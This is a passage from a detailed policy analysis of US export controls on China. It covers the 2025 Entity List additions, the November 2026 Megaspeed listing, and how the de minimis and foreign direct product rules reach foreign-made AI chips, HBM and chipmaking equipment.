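| 16 January | 11 | 11 | 0 | Zhipu, RSLaser |
| 25 March | 12 | 11 | 11 | Inspur units, BAAI, Nettrix |
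| 28 March | 70 | 42 | 0 | Aerospace institutes, Scikro |
| 12 September | 32 | 23 | 2 | Fudan Microelectronics, Sangon Biotech |
| 8 October | 29 | 19 | 0 | Arrow, Goodview Global |
| **Total** | **183** | **131** | **27** | |

Of the 131 Chinese entries, 128 are for named parties and three are for addresses. Published totals vary. In March, for example, BIS announced 80 entities. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg counted 82, with 53 in China, while the law firm Fredrikson gave 80, with 54 from China, in *Additions to Entity List*.

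The counts of 80 and 82 differ because Rajabi and Silk Road Trading have entries under both China and Iran. Without any such repeats, the year's total is 175 different parties and three addresses. The two rules have 53 entries under China, so Fredrikson's 54 may include Inspur Taiwan, a Chinese group's subsidiary that BIS listed under Taiwan.

BIS sorts entries by destination rather than by the nationality of a company's owners. Its heading for China includes Hong Kong, and in October it also included two subsidiaries of Arrow Electronics, an American distributor. Sophgo's Singapore company is listed under Singapore. The number of Chinese-owned companies would therefore differ from the 131 entries under China, but the rules do not give enough information about ownership to count them.

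BIS announced the March additions on March 25 and published the two rules containing them on March 28. One rule took effect on March 25 and the other on March 28. Someone who treats the press release and the Federal Register notices as separate events could count the same companies twice.

Some totals also cover only part of the year. The law firm Miller & Chevalier (2026) lists 82 additions in March, 32 in September and 29 in October. These add up to 143 and leave out the 40 additions made in January.

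### How much of it was about chips

Sorting the 131 Chinese entries by the main reason BIS gave for each produces the following breakdown.

| Main reason | Entries | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Military research, equipment and training | 47 | 36% |
| Chips, AI and supercomputers | 45 | 34% |
| Iran and armed groups it supports | 24 | 18% |
| Quantum technology | 8 | 6% |
| Supplying other listed parties or their suppliers | 6 | 5% |
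| Pakistan's nuclear programme | 1 | 1% |

Of the 45 entries, 24 are for companies that design chips, make them or supply chipmaking equipment. Ten are for Zhipu and the AI companies listed with it, nine are for supercomputer and server companies, and two are for BAAI and Beijing Innovation Wisdom, which BIS accused of working on both AI models and chips. The 24 chip entries make up about 18 percent of the year's Chinese entries.

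Some listings could reasonably go in another row. Peng Cheng Laboratory is known for its AI supercomputers, but BIS listed it over military research. The names of the four NetForward companies suggest electronics, but BIS mentioned only the risk that they would divert goods to listed parties. Moving these five entries into the chip and AI group would raise its share to 38 percent.

The number of entries is also a poor measure of economic weight, since a large server maker and a small Hong Kong trading company each count once. Several of the chip listings are for branches of one business. The Sophgo rule alone accounts for 14 of the 45.

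The Biden administration added 25 of the 45 chip and AI entries in the first sixteen days of January, and the Trump administration added the other 20 in March and September. The Trump administration added more Chinese entries overall, 95 compared with the Biden administration's 36 in January, but most of the 95 concerned military research or Iran.

### The removal of Arrow China

BIS listed Arrow China Electronics Trading on 8 October, among the ten companies it linked to components in drones flown by the Houthis and other Iranian proxies. BIS's *Revisions to the Entity List* (2025) removed the company on 10 November. BIS also deleted six aliases from the entry for Arrow Electronics (Hong Kong), but kept that company on the list.

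BIS said it had received more information about how the aliases related to Arrow China, as well as commitments to strengthen export compliance. It concluded that the removed parties did not pose a significant risk. After the removal, 130 of the year's Chinese entries remained.

The removal is more likely to have been made for the reason given in the notice than as a concession to China. Arrow's parent company is American and had its own reasons to ask for a quick correction. BIS also left the Hong Kong company listed, which would be odd if it had wanted to make a gesture to China. The timing does raise the question, because the Federal Register printed the removal directly after the notice in which the Bureau of Industry and Security (2025) suspended the Affiliates Rule for a year, following a trade truce with Beijing.

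### A year without additions

BIS stopped adding names after October 2025. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington research institute, described the slowdown in *Entity List Additions Cool to Their Slowest Pace Since 2008* (2026). Miller & Chevalier counted no additions or removals in the first half of 2026, and news reports about the Megaspeed listing mention no other additions between June and November.

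CSIS argued that the Entity List loses value when it stops growing, because buyers of restricted goods keep switching to new intermediaries. A trading company set up after October 2025 would not have been on the list unless it used a listed address. BIS was still relying on the list to punish violations. When CSIS wrote, six of the seven export enforcement actions so far in 2026 had involved breaches of Entity List restrictions.

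Some evidence suggests that officials held back listings to protect the truce. Warren's letter of July 2026 cited press reports that the administration had blocked more than 100 proposed listings. In November 2026, before leaving on a trip to Asia, President Trump defended Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick over the failure to list Megaspeed. According to ChinaTechNews.com's *US blacklists Megaspeed, targeting firm central to Nvidia crisis* (2026), Trump said that Lutnick was simply being careful not to upset China. This is a fairly direct acknowledgement, although it concerned only one company.

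The evidence about the list as a whole is weaker. BIS stopped listing companies from any country, and a truce with China does not obviously explain why it would stop listing Turkish or Pakistani ones. Slower work at BIS may have contributed, since the agency was also processing fewer licence applications. But if press reports of more than 100 blocked proposals are accurate, staff were still proposing companies and someone above them was stopping the listings.

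Holding back listings for diplomatic reasons would not necessarily break the rules. The listing standard covers foreign policy as well as national security, and BIS has changed the list for diplomatic purposes. The rule that listed Zhipu also removed three Indian nuclear and minerals organisations, and BIS gave closer energy cooperation with India as the reason. BIS published and explained that decision, but officials do not have to publish anything when they decide against a listing.

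### Megaspeed before the listing

Megaspeed began as a spin-off from 7Road, a Chinese video game company, and grew into a data-centre business operating in several Southeast Asian countries. The Commerce Department began investigating Megaspeed in 2024 after finding suspicious activity while monitoring for chip diversion. Investigators have looked into who owns the company and whether it smuggled Nvidia chips into China.

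Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026) summarises a joint statement on the case that the Commerce and Justice departments issued on 17 November 2026. In May 2025 Commerce asked Nvidia for records of its direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed. In June Nvidia put the company on its internal "no sell" list. That month Commerce agents, working with Singaporean law enforcement, inspected a Megaspeed site and interviewed Alice Huang, then the chief executive. The Justice Department later took the lead in a criminal investigation.

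BIS did not list Megaspeed then, and the company was still unlisted on 10 November 2026, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Commerce Has Not Added Megaspeed to Trade Blacklist* (2026). Megaspeed had known of the investigation since at least June 2025, when agents questioned its chief executive. Secrecy therefore cannot have been much of a reason to leave it off the list, although prosecutors sometimes prefer that other agencies avoid public action while they build a case.

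In October 2025, the New York Times reported that the US Commerce Department was investigating whether Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company that had bought about $2 billion of Nvidia chips, was helping Chinese companies get around US export rules. Singapore police said they were also investigating the company. Nvidia said it had found no evidence that the chips had been diverted.

Commerce has only one vote on the End-User Review Committee, but it controls when a proposal goes to a vote, and BIS drafts the rule afterwards. If Bessent's account is accurate, the delay probably came in either scheduling the vote or drafting the rule. Republican Senator Pete Ricketts proposed a bill that would have given Commerce 30 days to decide on Megaspeed and imposed restrictions in the meantime.

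### The listing of 23 November 2026

BIS filed the rule, Federal Register document 2026-23999, on 23 November, hours after Nvidia's board reinstated Jensen Huang. 日本時事新聞 reported that it applied from the same day. The official publication date was 25 November. The rule contains seven entries:

| Destination | Listed companies |
|---|---|
| Singapore | Megaspeed International Pte. Ltd.; Swiftdata Pte. Ltd.; Apex Enterprise Solutions (Singapore) Private Limited |
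| Malaysia | PT Megaspeed International; Speedmatrix Sdn Bhd; MSFusion Sdn. Bhd. |
| Thailand | Megaspeed (Thailand) Co., Ltd. |

BIS gave "7Road International" as an alias for the Singapore and Thai Megaspeed companies. The licence requirement covers all items subject to the EAR, and licence applications face a presumption of denial.

BIS cited a "significant risk" that the seven would be or become involved in diverting advanced computing goods to unauthorised users or uses. Bot Mutiny pointed out that the rule does not state that any diversion took place or identify particular chips, sites or recipients. Such a risk is enough for a listing, but prosecutors would need much more for a conviction. No criminal charges against Megaspeed had been reported when BIS listed it.

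The listing probably had little effect on Nvidia's own sales, since Nvidia had stopped selling to Megaspeed seventeen months earlier. And the new data-centre rule already required licences for advanced AI chips going to all three countries, with applications reviewed case by case. The listing replaced that review with a presumption of denial for these seven companies and extended the licence requirement to ordinary goods. It also gave resellers and server makers a public name to check.

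Some supporters of stricter controls doubted that the listing would work even for AI chips, because BIS had left out the footnote it often uses to bring foreign-made goods under a listing. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, questioned whether BIS could stop Megaspeed from buying AI chips if the listing lacked that footnote. BIS spokesperson Thomas Wackman disagreed, saying that exporting advanced chips to Megaspeed was now unlawful even if the chips came from outside the United States. Another Commerce official said that existing rules already gave BIS jurisdiction over all AI chips shipped abroad, as *US blacklists Megaspeed, targeting firm central to Nvidia crisis* reported.

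BIS had also left the footnote out of Zhipu's entries, but Zhipu is in China, where other rules on AI chips already applied. The seven new companies are in Southeast Asia, so Zhipu's example does not settle the argument. The effect of the missing footnote depends on whether another direct product rule covers foreign-made AI chips bound for those countries. If one does, the omission matters only for other foreign-made goods.

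### Apex, Alibaba and the denials

Apex Enterprise Solutions is a subsidiary of Alibaba, the Chinese e-commerce and cloud company, according to *U.S. Adds Alibaba-Linked Firm and Megaspeed Entities to Export Blacklist* (2026). BIS did not name a parent company in the rule or explain how Apex was connected to Megaspeed. It gave the same one-sentence reason for all seven companies, so outsiders cannot tell whether it suspected Apex of dealing with Megaspeed or of something separate.

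Alibaba said that Apex had never diverted advanced chips subject to US export restrictions, and that it would use all legal means to protect its rights and reputation. Its legal options are limited, as the Changji Esquel case showed. The listing does not restrict Alibaba itself, and the suspended Affiliates Rule would not either, because it does not cover a listed company's parent. Commerce had approved large sales of AI chips to Alibaba during the previous year, so the US government was treating Alibaba as an acceptable customer while treating one of its subsidiaries as a diversion risk.

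Megaspeed has denied wrongdoing and says it complies with US and local law. Before the listing, it said that Alice Huang had left in August 2025 and that it had hired outside lawyers to investigate the reports about its chip business. It also said that no verifiable evidence supported the allegations. After the listing, Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, said that investigations into Megaspeed and talks with the American authorities were continuing. He added that Singapore did not want companies to use the country to get around US export controls.

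## How US parts and US technology bring foreign-made goods under US law

The argument over Megaspeed's missing footnote arose because a listing restricts only items that are subject to the EAR. A chip that a factory in Taiwan makes and sells abroad is subject to the EAR only if it contains enough controlled American content (the de minimis rule) or meets the conditions of a direct product rule, which depend partly on how the chip was made.

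### Counting American content

To apply the de minimis rule, § 734.4, a foreign manufacturer works out how much of its product's value is controlled US content:

**Share (%) = value of controlled US content ÷ value of the foreign-made product × 100**

A foreign-made product is subject to the EAR if its share of relevant US content is above the threshold for its destination. BIS sets the threshold at 25 percent for most countries, including China, and at 10 percent for Country Groups E:1 and E:2, which include Cuba, Iran and North Korea. For some products the threshold is zero, so any amount of that content is enough. These products include some powerful computers, some chipmaking machines that contain an American chip, and goods that contain certain American military or satellite parts and are going to a country under an arms embargo.

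Suppose a company in Malaysia builds a $10,000 server that contains $2,000 of controlled US content, or 20 percent of its value. The server is outside the rule if it is going to China, where the threshold is 25 percent, but subject to the EAR if it is going to Iran, where the threshold is 10 percent. If it is one of the computers with a zero threshold, it would be subject to the EAR even if the relevant American chips inside it had cost $20.

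Content counts as "controlled" only if it would need a BIS licence to be shipped on its own to the finished product's destination country. Some American chips need a licence for Iran but not for China, so the same server might contain $2,000 of controlled content if shipped to Shanghai and $3,000 if shipped to Tehran. The manufacturer has to repeat the calculation for each destination. It must use fair market prices, so an American company can't keep its foreign subsidiary's products under the threshold by selling the subsidiary underpriced parts.

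BIS tells manufacturers to ignore the Entity List when they work out which US parts are controlled. A foreign-made server therefore has the same US share whether it is going to a listed Chinese company or an unlisted one. An ordinary American power supply would need a licence if shipped to the listed company by itself, but it doesn't count towards the US share when it is part of a foreign-made server.

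The calculation also leaves out the technology and source code used to design or produce the goods. A chip designed with American software and made on American machines can still have a US share of zero. Chips for Huawei, the Chinese maker of phones and telecom equipment, were in this position when BIS listed the company in 2019.

### Goods made with American technology

The direct product rules are in § 734.9. A foreign-made item is subject to the EAR under one of these rules only if it meets all of the rule's conditions, which are of three kinds:

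- **How it was made.** Someone made the item directly with listed US technology or software, or in a plant that is itself a product of such technology, or with major equipment that is.
- **What it is.** Some of the rules cover only items under particular codes, while others cover any item.
- **Where it is going.** The item must be going to a covered country, use or party, or into a product that is.

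An archived guide for exporters, *General Prohibition No. 3*, turns one branch of the Huawei rule into four questions. An item is subject to the EAR under that branch only if the exporter answers yes to all four.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Section 734.9 Foreign "Direct Product" Rules (FDPR)* (2024) lists twelve of these rules. One covers only satellites and related items, while another, which applies to certain Russian and Belarusian military users, covers any item made with technology on the Commerce Control List or with equipment made using such technology.

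A "direct product" is the immediate result of using technology or software, and it can be a process or service as well as a physical object. The word "immediate" limits the rules. According to BIS, if a phone company uses American software only at the engineering stage, the direct product is usually the phone's design, not the phone. But American software can still bring a foreign chip under US law in two steps, because a design is also technology. If the design is subject to the EAR and has one of the listed codes, a chip that a foundry makes from it can be a direct product of that design.

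A "major component" of a plant is equipment that is essential to producing an item, including testing equipment. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addition of Huawei Non-U.S. Affiliates to the Entity List* (2020) treats equipment as essential if it is involved in any stage of production, from product engineering through assembly to inspection and quality assurance. Even a single machine that tests finished chips can be a major component. The bureau wrote the definition for Huawei and later confirmed that it applies to all the direct product rules (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2022).

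The machine used to make a chip doesn't have to be American either. *US Government Hurls Another Export Control Grenade at Huawei* (2020), a guide to the first Huawei rule by the law firm ArentFox Schiff, gives the example of a Taiwanese factory that uses a Chinese machine to make a chip for a listed Chinese company. US law covers the chip because the machine is essential to making it and was built using American technology.

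### The rule before Huawei

The law firm Akin Gump dates the original direct product rule to May 1959. The rule changed only slightly over the following decades and took roughly its present form in 1996. BIS now calls it the National Security rule.

This rule applies only under three narrow conditions. The US technology must be sensitive enough that its foreign recipient normally has to give a written assurance that it will not pass the technology or its direct products on to certain countries. The foreign-made item must itself be under national security controls. The item must also be going to a country in one of three groups, which together include China, Russia and Iran. BIS later added similar rules for satellites and for some less sensitive military goods.

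Most commercial products failed at least one of these conditions. Hughes Hubbard's *BIS Introduces Significant Restrictions on Huawei* (2020) explains that foreign manufacturers could therefore use controlled American equipment and technology to make and sell most goods without coming under US export controls.

### Why the 2019 listing did not stop the foundries

BIS added Huawei and 68 of its affiliates outside the United States to the Entity List on 16 May 2019. It added 46 more affiliates that August and another 38 in August 2020, for a total of 153 Huawei companies. Federal prosecutors in New York had charged Huawei with breaking US laws and accused it of deceiving and obstructing American investigators. BIS listed the affiliates because it thought Huawei would otherwise use them to get around its own listing.

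From then on, American companies needed a licence to send Huawei chips, software or technology. A temporary general licence, which BIS extended several times, still allowed them to keep existing Huawei networks running, support phones that people already owned, and share information about security flaws. This protected American users as well as Huawei. A trade association told BIS that as many as a quarter of US rural carriers used Huawei equipment. BIS let the licence expire in August 2020 and kept only the part on security research, which is now footnote 2 to the Entity List.

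HiSilicon, Huawei's chip-design company, has its own entry on the list. It had no foundry and relied on TSMC for its most advanced chips. The listing restricted what American suppliers could send to HiSilicon but did not stop TSMC from sending it chips that were not subject to the EAR.

Under the old rules, most chips made abroad with US technology were not subject to US export controls. A bare chip made in Taiwan contained no American parts to count, so the de minimis rule did not cover it. The old direct product rule covered only chips under national security controls, which excluded ordinary commercial chips. TSMC could therefore make a HiSilicon processor on American machines and deliver it to Huawei without BIS's permission.

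To solve this problem, BIS had to bring the foundry's chips under the EAR. Adding more Huawei affiliates to the list could not have worked, because each new entry would have restricted the same set of goods.

### The May 2020 rule and the chips it missed

On 15 May 2020 BIS created footnote 1 to the Entity List and attached it to Huawei and its 114 listed affiliates. An item could now be subject to the EAR because of the company that would receive it. BIS also dropped the requirement that the item be under national security controls, and it widened the range of US technology that could bring an item under the EAR. The wider range covered much of American chip, computer and telecom technology, including some under only the lightest controls.

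BIS limited the rule to goods that came from Huawei's own work, in either of two ways:

- **Huawei had produced or developed the item** using the listed technology or software. A chip design that HiSilicon drew with American design software would qualify.
- **A foreign plant had made the item from Huawei's software or technology**, using essential equipment that was a product of the listed US technology. A HiSilicon chip from a Taiwanese foundry would qualify, even if the design itself was not subject to the EAR.

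Under a 120-day grace period, foundries could ship chips without a new licence before 14 September if they had begun production before 15 May.

The rule blocked HiSilicon's chips, but Huawei could still buy chips designed by other companies. The law firm ArentFox Schiff gave the example of a chip that a company designs with American technology and has made in Taiwan, without Huawei's help or any changes for Huawei. That chip remained outside the EAR, so the company could sell it to Huawei. The firm told clients that they did not have to redesign their compliance programmes or foreign factories if they did no design work with Huawei or other marked companies.

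It was also hard to tell who had designed a chip. One company commented that a single firm rarely produces or develops a whole semiconductor product, because firms share development and mix their technologies. It suggested that BIS exclude items that Huawei had not wholly or mainly designed, and items for which Huawei had only provided specifications. Other commenters pointed out ways Huawei could keep buying goods made with American technology.

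### The August 2020 rule

On 17 August BIS removed the condition about Huawei's designs. This ended the need to trace who had designed a chip and extended the rule to more chips. A plant's products could now be subject to the EAR "no matter from whose design" they came. The standard Taiwanese chip in ArentFox Schiff's example now needed a licence if its maker knew it was for Huawei.

The table compares the old rule with the two versions of footnote 1.

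| Rule | US technology that counts | Foreign items covered | Where they are going |
|---|---|---|---|
| National Security rule | Technology or software that requires a written assurance | Items under national security controls | Countries in groups D:1, E:1 and E:2 |
| Footnote 1, May 2020 | A long list for chips, computers and telecoms | Items that Huawei produced or developed, or that a plant made from its technology | Huawei and its listed affiliates |
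| Footnote 1, August 2020 | The same areas of technology | Any item | Deals involving those companies, or products that they make, buy or order |

The last column of the August rule prevents Huawei from getting the chips through another company. An item is covered if the seller knows a footnote 1 company is a party to the transaction, whether as purchaser, consignee or end user. It is also covered if the seller knows it will go into, or be used to produce or develop, a part or piece of equipment that such a company makes, buys or orders. A foundry that sells chips to an independent phone factory therefore needs a licence if it knows the factory is building phones for Huawei.

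BIS applied the same reasoning to unfinished goods. A company that makes wafers may need a licence to send them to a chip manufacturer if it knows that Huawei is a party to the sale of the finished chips. This can apply even if Huawei places the order and someone else receives the chips.

Suppliers often know that some of their parts will end up with Huawei but not which ones. BIS expects these suppliers to ask their customers. If a customer says that 30 percent of the parts are for Huawei products, only those parts need a licence. If the customer doesn't answer, the whole shipment needs one.

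Using a covered chip doesn't automatically make the finished product subject to the EAR. A foreign company that puts the chip into a camera has to check the camera separately against the de minimis rule and the other direct product rules. Even if the camera is outside all of them, the company must confirm that someone obtained a licence for the chip before sending the camera to Huawei. BIS treats shipping without that confirmation as a possible violation by the camera maker, because the EAR prohibits dealing in goods knowing that a violation has occurred or is about to occur.

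The August rule kept the deadline of 14 September for chips already in production. TSMC stopped supplying Huawei then, because the chips it made for Huawei had become subject to the EAR and the listing now applied to them. A plain listing restricts only goods that are already subject to the EAR, while a footnote changes which goods are subject to it when a particular company is involved. Foundries could give up Huawei as a customer, apply for licences that BIS would in most cases presume to deny, or try to make chips without any of the listed American technology.

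### Should US law cover goods with no US content?

The usual objection is that these goods have too little connection with the United States. *The Extraterritorial Reach of US Export Control Law* (Voetelink, 2023) describes items with no US-origin content that are traded between companies outside the United States and never enter the country. The 2020 changes made the objection more serious. According to Voetelink, a legal scholar at the Netherlands Defence Academy, the direct product rules then targeted a specific business and covered less sensitive items for the first time. Voetelink concludes that US security concerns can in principle justify the rules under international law, but that the United States should explain its decisions better.

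BIS mainly argued for equal treatment of American and foreign companies. After the 2019 listing, an American company needed a licence to sell Huawei even an ordinary chip and would probably not get one, but a foreign competitor could use American technology to make a comparable chip and sell it to Huawei freely. BIS called this an "uneven playing field". It is a good argument, because a listing that moves sales from American companies to foreign ones still leaves Huawei with its chips.

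BIS used the same argument to reject a request to exempt older technology. An industry association had asked it to leave out products such as radio chips made with processes available since 2011 or earlier, arguing that they mattered much less for security. BIS replied that it wanted to review all transactions with Huawei, as it did for US-origin goods. This is at least consistent, because if an American company needs a licence to sell Huawei a ten-year-old chip, exempting foreign ones would bring back the advantage that BIS was trying to remove.

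Equal treatment does not explain why so little American technology is enough to bring a product under US law. Under the de minimis rule, a foreign server going to China can have 24 percent controlled US content and remain outside the EAR. Under footnote 1, one testing machine built with specified American technology can make every chip it tests subject to the EAR. A commenter pointed out in 2020 that BIS disregards small amounts of US content elsewhere. BIS responded by removing the condition about Huawei's designs, which did not address the point. A better answer would be that the price of parts is a poor measure of dependence on technology. If a factory cannot make a chip without a particular American etching machine, the chip depends completely on that machine, even though it contains none of the machine's parts. This argument justifies covering goods made on equipment that is hard to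 replace, but it is less convincing for a routine tester that the factory could buy from another supplier.

The 1959 rule was designed for technology whose recipients normally promised not to send it, or what they made with it, to certain countries. Footnote 1 also covers technology under much lighter controls, which recipients could often obtain without that promise. BIS made no exception for machines that foundries had bought before 2020. A foundry could therefore buy a machine with no restrictions on the chips it produced, and years later need American permission to sell some of them to one customer.

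These rules give foreign manufacturers a reason to avoid American technology. ArentFox Schiff asked in May 2020 what would stop them from replacing the American design software and test equipment in their factories wherever they could buy an alternative. BIS's broad definition of a "major component" makes this difficult, because a foundry would have to replace its American machines and also any Dutch, Japanese or Chinese machine whose maker used the listed US technology to build it.

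## The direct product rules written for AI chips and chipmaking equipment

Footnote 1 applies to one customer, Huawei. Between October 2022 and December 2024, BIS wrote five more direct product rules, for AI chips, supercomputers and the machines that make advanced chips. Three of the five also apply to buyers who are not on the Entity List.

### The rules of October 2022

On 7 October 2022, BIS created ECCN 3A090 for AI chips and ECCN 4A090 for computers and related products that contain those chips. It issued direct product rules in the same package so that the controls would cover foreign-made goods.

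The advanced computing rule, § 734.9(h), covers AI chips and the equipment built around them. A product meets the rule's technology test if it is the direct product of listed US technology or software, or if a foreign plant made it with essential equipment that is itself such a direct product. The list includes much of the US technology for designing and making chips, computers and telecom equipment, so one American etching machine in a foundry can be enough to meet the test. The product must also fall under 3A090, 4A090 or one of several related codes. Most of the related codes end in ".z" and cover goods such as servers and network equipment that contain an AI chip or perform like one.

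The supercomputer rule, § 734.9(i), has a nearly identical list of technologies but no list of products. It covers any foreign-made item that meets the technology test if the seller knows the item will help to build, run or repair a supercomputer in China. The EAR define a supercomputer as a system that can perform at least 100 petaflops (100 million billion calculations a second) in 64-bit arithmetic, or 200 in 32-bit, within 41,600 cubic feet. A Korean company can therefore need a licence to sell a memory chip for such a machine, even if no AI chip code covers the chip.

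The footnote 4 rule depends on the buyer. In October 2022 BIS added the footnote 4 designation to 28 Chinese entities already on the Entity List. Like the footnote 1 rule for Huawei, it covers any foreign-made item that meets the technology test if a designated company is a party to the deal or if the item will go into something the company makes, buys or orders. Its technology list is slightly longer than the footnote 1 list because it includes encryption software and technology.

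A footnote 4 designation makes a large difference to a chip designer. Sophgo has one, so a Taiwanese foundry needs a licence to make even a simple chip for it. Zhipu is on the Entity List without the designation, so it can still buy simple foreign-made chips that are not otherwise subject to the EAR. Neither company can buy an H200 without a licence, because the advanced computing rule covers H200s for any buyer in China.

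### How the AI chip rule came to apply worldwide

In 2022 the advanced computing rule covered AI chips bound for China. A Chinese company could still have chips delivered to a subsidiary elsewhere, and a trader in another country could buy chips and send them on to China. In October 2023 BIS extended the controls to Country Groups D:1, D:4 and D:5, which include much of the Middle East and Central Asia, except for close US partners in those groups. It also extended them to chips going anywhere for a company if that company or its ultimate parent is headquartered in Macau or a D:5 country.

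The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have required a licence to send AI chips almost anywhere. It could cover chips made in Taiwan only if US law applied to them wherever they were sent, so BIS made the advanced computing rule apply worldwide. In May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule. According to Morrison Foerster, companies were then unsure which parts were still valid.

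When BIS formally rescinded the rule in November 2026, its notice described the removal of the worldwide licence requirement "and other regulatory changes". But according to Morrison Foerster's analysis of the new text, BIS removed most of the rule and kept the worldwide scope of § 734.9(h). BIS also removed 4E091, the ECCN for AI model weights, on which the separate direct product rule for weights had depended.

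An H200 shipped from Taiwan to France is subject to the EAR, although the seller does not usually need a licence. This worldwide scope lets BIS apply the Entity List and the new data-centre control to a Taiwanese chip in any country.

The worldwide scope resolves most of the argument over Megaspeed's missing footnote. The country groups in BIS's 2023 rule did not include Singapore, Malaysia or Thailand, so an H200 sold from Taiwan to Megaspeed in Singapore would have been subject to the EAR only if Megaspeed had its headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in China or another D:5 country. With a worldwide scope, the chip is subject to the EAR wherever the buyer is located or headquartered, and the listing then requires a licence. If Morrison Foerster has read the rule correctly, BIS's spokesperson was right that the listing restricts foreign-made AI chips. Megaspeed can still buy other foreign-made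 goods, such as ordinary switches or cooling equipment, from foreign suppliers if no other part of the EAR covers them.

### The December 2024 package

BIS found that Chinese companies it was concerned about kept buying chipmaking machines from outside the United States. American toolmakers already needed a licence to supply China's advanced factories, while their foreign competitors could often sell without one, even if they used US technology or chips made with it. On 2 December 2024 BIS issued two more direct product rules, and exporters had until 31 December to comply.

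A companion rule added 140 entities to the Entity List and changed 14 existing entries. In all, 16 entities received the new footnote 5, which BIS created for those that were supporting China's production of advanced chips or might do so. Advanced chips are, roughly, processors made at the 16- or 14-nanometre level or below and memory chips of comparable sophistication. The earlier controls applied to factories making such chips, but each supplier had to find out for itself which factories those were, so suppliers had asked BIS to publish the names.

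The chipmaking equipment rule, § 734.9(k), covers the machines that BIS considers essential to advanced chips, including certain etching, deposition and lithography tools. It applies to any buyer in Macau or Country Group D:5. The footnote 5 rule, § 734.9(e)(3), covers a wider range of other machines, some of them fairly ordinary, but only in deals that involve a company marked with footnote 5 or equipment that it makes, buys or orders. The two lists of machines do not overlap, but a footnote 5 factory in China is still subject to the controls on the most advanced machines because the chipmaking equipment rule applies to it too.

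#### Machines that contain a chip

Both rules have a technology test that BIS had not used before. A machine can meet it by containing something, usually a chip, that a foreign plant made with equipment based on listed US technology. For example, a machine that a Korean company designs with its own software and builds on Korean tools still meets the test if its controller chip comes from a Taiwanese foundry with American equipment.

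Nearly every chip qualifies. BIS concluded from supply-chain data that American tools, or foreign tools based on US technology, are so common in chip factories that exporters can presume any chip was made with at least one of them. BIS treats even one chip in a machine on either list as a "red flag", a warning sign that the exporter must resolve before shipping.

BIS justified the test by arguing that such machines depend on a critical component that no one could have made without US technology. However, the rule does not require the chip to be critical, so a chip that controls a cooling fan counts as much as one that controls the plasma. A narrower test would be hard to apply because someone would have to decide which of a machine's many chips were critical, but the broad test covers some machines that have very little connection to the United States.

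The test covers only chips from plants outside the United States, which left a gap for chips made in America. A Japanese toolmaker might have avoided the rule by buying its controller chips from a factory in Texas. BIS closed the gap by setting the de minimis threshold at zero for machines that contain certain US-origin chips. The ordinary 25 percent threshold would almost never have covered these machines, because they can cost millions of dollars and a controller chip is a tiny part of that price.

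#### The exempted countries

BIS exempted most exports from 33 countries, including Japan, the Netherlands, Germany and the United Kingdom. South Korea, Taiwan, Singapore, Malaysia and Israel are not among them. BIS said it chose the 33 because their governments belong to multilateral export control arrangements and have the authority to control the important machines themselves.

The chipmaking equipment rule exempts the 33 countries without requiring them to control the same machines or apply the same licence policy as the United States. Any other country must do both to earn an exemption for a machine. A machine that the Netherlands has chosen not to control can therefore go to China without a US licence under this rule, while Korea would have to meet both conditions to get the same treatment.

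The equipment rule's exemption for 33 countries does not cover a seller whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in Macau or a D:5 country. Without this limit, a Chinese toolmaker could avoid the rule by opening a factory in Hungary, one of the 33, and shipping from there.

#### High-bandwidth memory

The package also added controls on high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the stacks of memory chips that sit beside an AI processor and feed it data. BIS wanted to slow China's production of its own AI chips, which relied on imported HBM. It listed HBM in a new paragraph of 3A090, so the advanced computing rule now covers HBM that Korean companies make with American equipment.

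The control depends on a measure called memory bandwidth density:

**Memory bandwidth density = bandwidth in gigabytes per second ÷ area in square millimetres**

An HBM stack needs a licence for China if its bandwidth density is above 2 gigabytes a second per square millimetre. A stack that moves 400 gigabytes a second and takes up 100 square millimetres has a density of 4. Every HBM stack in production in December 2024 was above the limit, according to BIS. BIS chose density over total bandwidth because a chip designer could otherwise have replaced one large stack with several smaller ones at little extra cost.

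BIS presumes it will approve licences for high-bandwidth memory (HBM) going to plants in China whose owners are headquartered outside Macau and the D:5 countries, and presumes it will deny the rest. A licence exception allows some slower stacks, with a memory bandwidth density below 3.3 gigabytes per second per square millimetre, to go to China for packaging. A packager that is not from the US or an allied country must send the finished chips back to the supplier, who counts the stacks. If more than 1 percent are missing and the supplier can't resolve the discrepancy, it must report this to BIS. HBM already packaged with a processor does not need separate permission because the controls on the finished chip apply instead.

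### The five rules compared

| Rule | Technology test | Foreign-made goods covered | Destination or party | Main exclusions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced computing, § 734.9(h) | Broad list for chips, computers and telecoms | AI chips, HBM and products built around AI chips | Worldwide | Many destinations need no licence unless an end-use or end-user control applies |
| Supercomputer, § 734.9(i) | Nearly the same list | Any item | Supercomputers in China, and parts for them | No general exemption for allied exporters |
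| Footnote 4, § 734.9(e)(2) | Nearly the same list | Any item | Deals involving marked companies, or products they make, buy or order | No general exemption for allied exporters |
| Footnote 5, § 734.9(e)(3) | Technology for chipmaking equipment, or a chip inside made with it | A wide range of chipmaking machines and some parts | Deals involving marked companies, or equipment they make, buy or order | Most exports from 33 countries |
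| Chipmaking equipment, § 734.9(k) | Technology for chipmaking equipment, or a chip inside made with it | The machines most important for advanced chips | Macau and Country Group D:5 | Exporters in the 33 countries or in countries with equivalent controls, unless their headquarters or parent is in Macau or a D:5 country |

### An AI chip made in Taiwan for a Chinese designer

Suppose a Chinese company that is not on the Entity List designs an AI chip for data centres. It hires a Taiwanese foundry to make the chip and ship it to Shanghai.

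1. Is the chip a covered product? It is fast enough for 3A090, so yes.
2. Does it meet the technology test? The foundry etches the wafers on American machines, so yes.
3. Is the destination covered? The rule applies worldwide, so yes. The chip is subject to the EAR.
4. Does the shipment need a licence? Section 742.6 requires one for these chips when they go to China, so yes.
5. Does a licence exception apply? The exception for less sensitive AI chips excludes the fastest ones made for data centres, so no.

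The foundry needs a licence, and BIS would review the application with a presumption of denial. The more lenient licensing policy of January 2026 would not apply, because the chips would be shipped from Taiwan.

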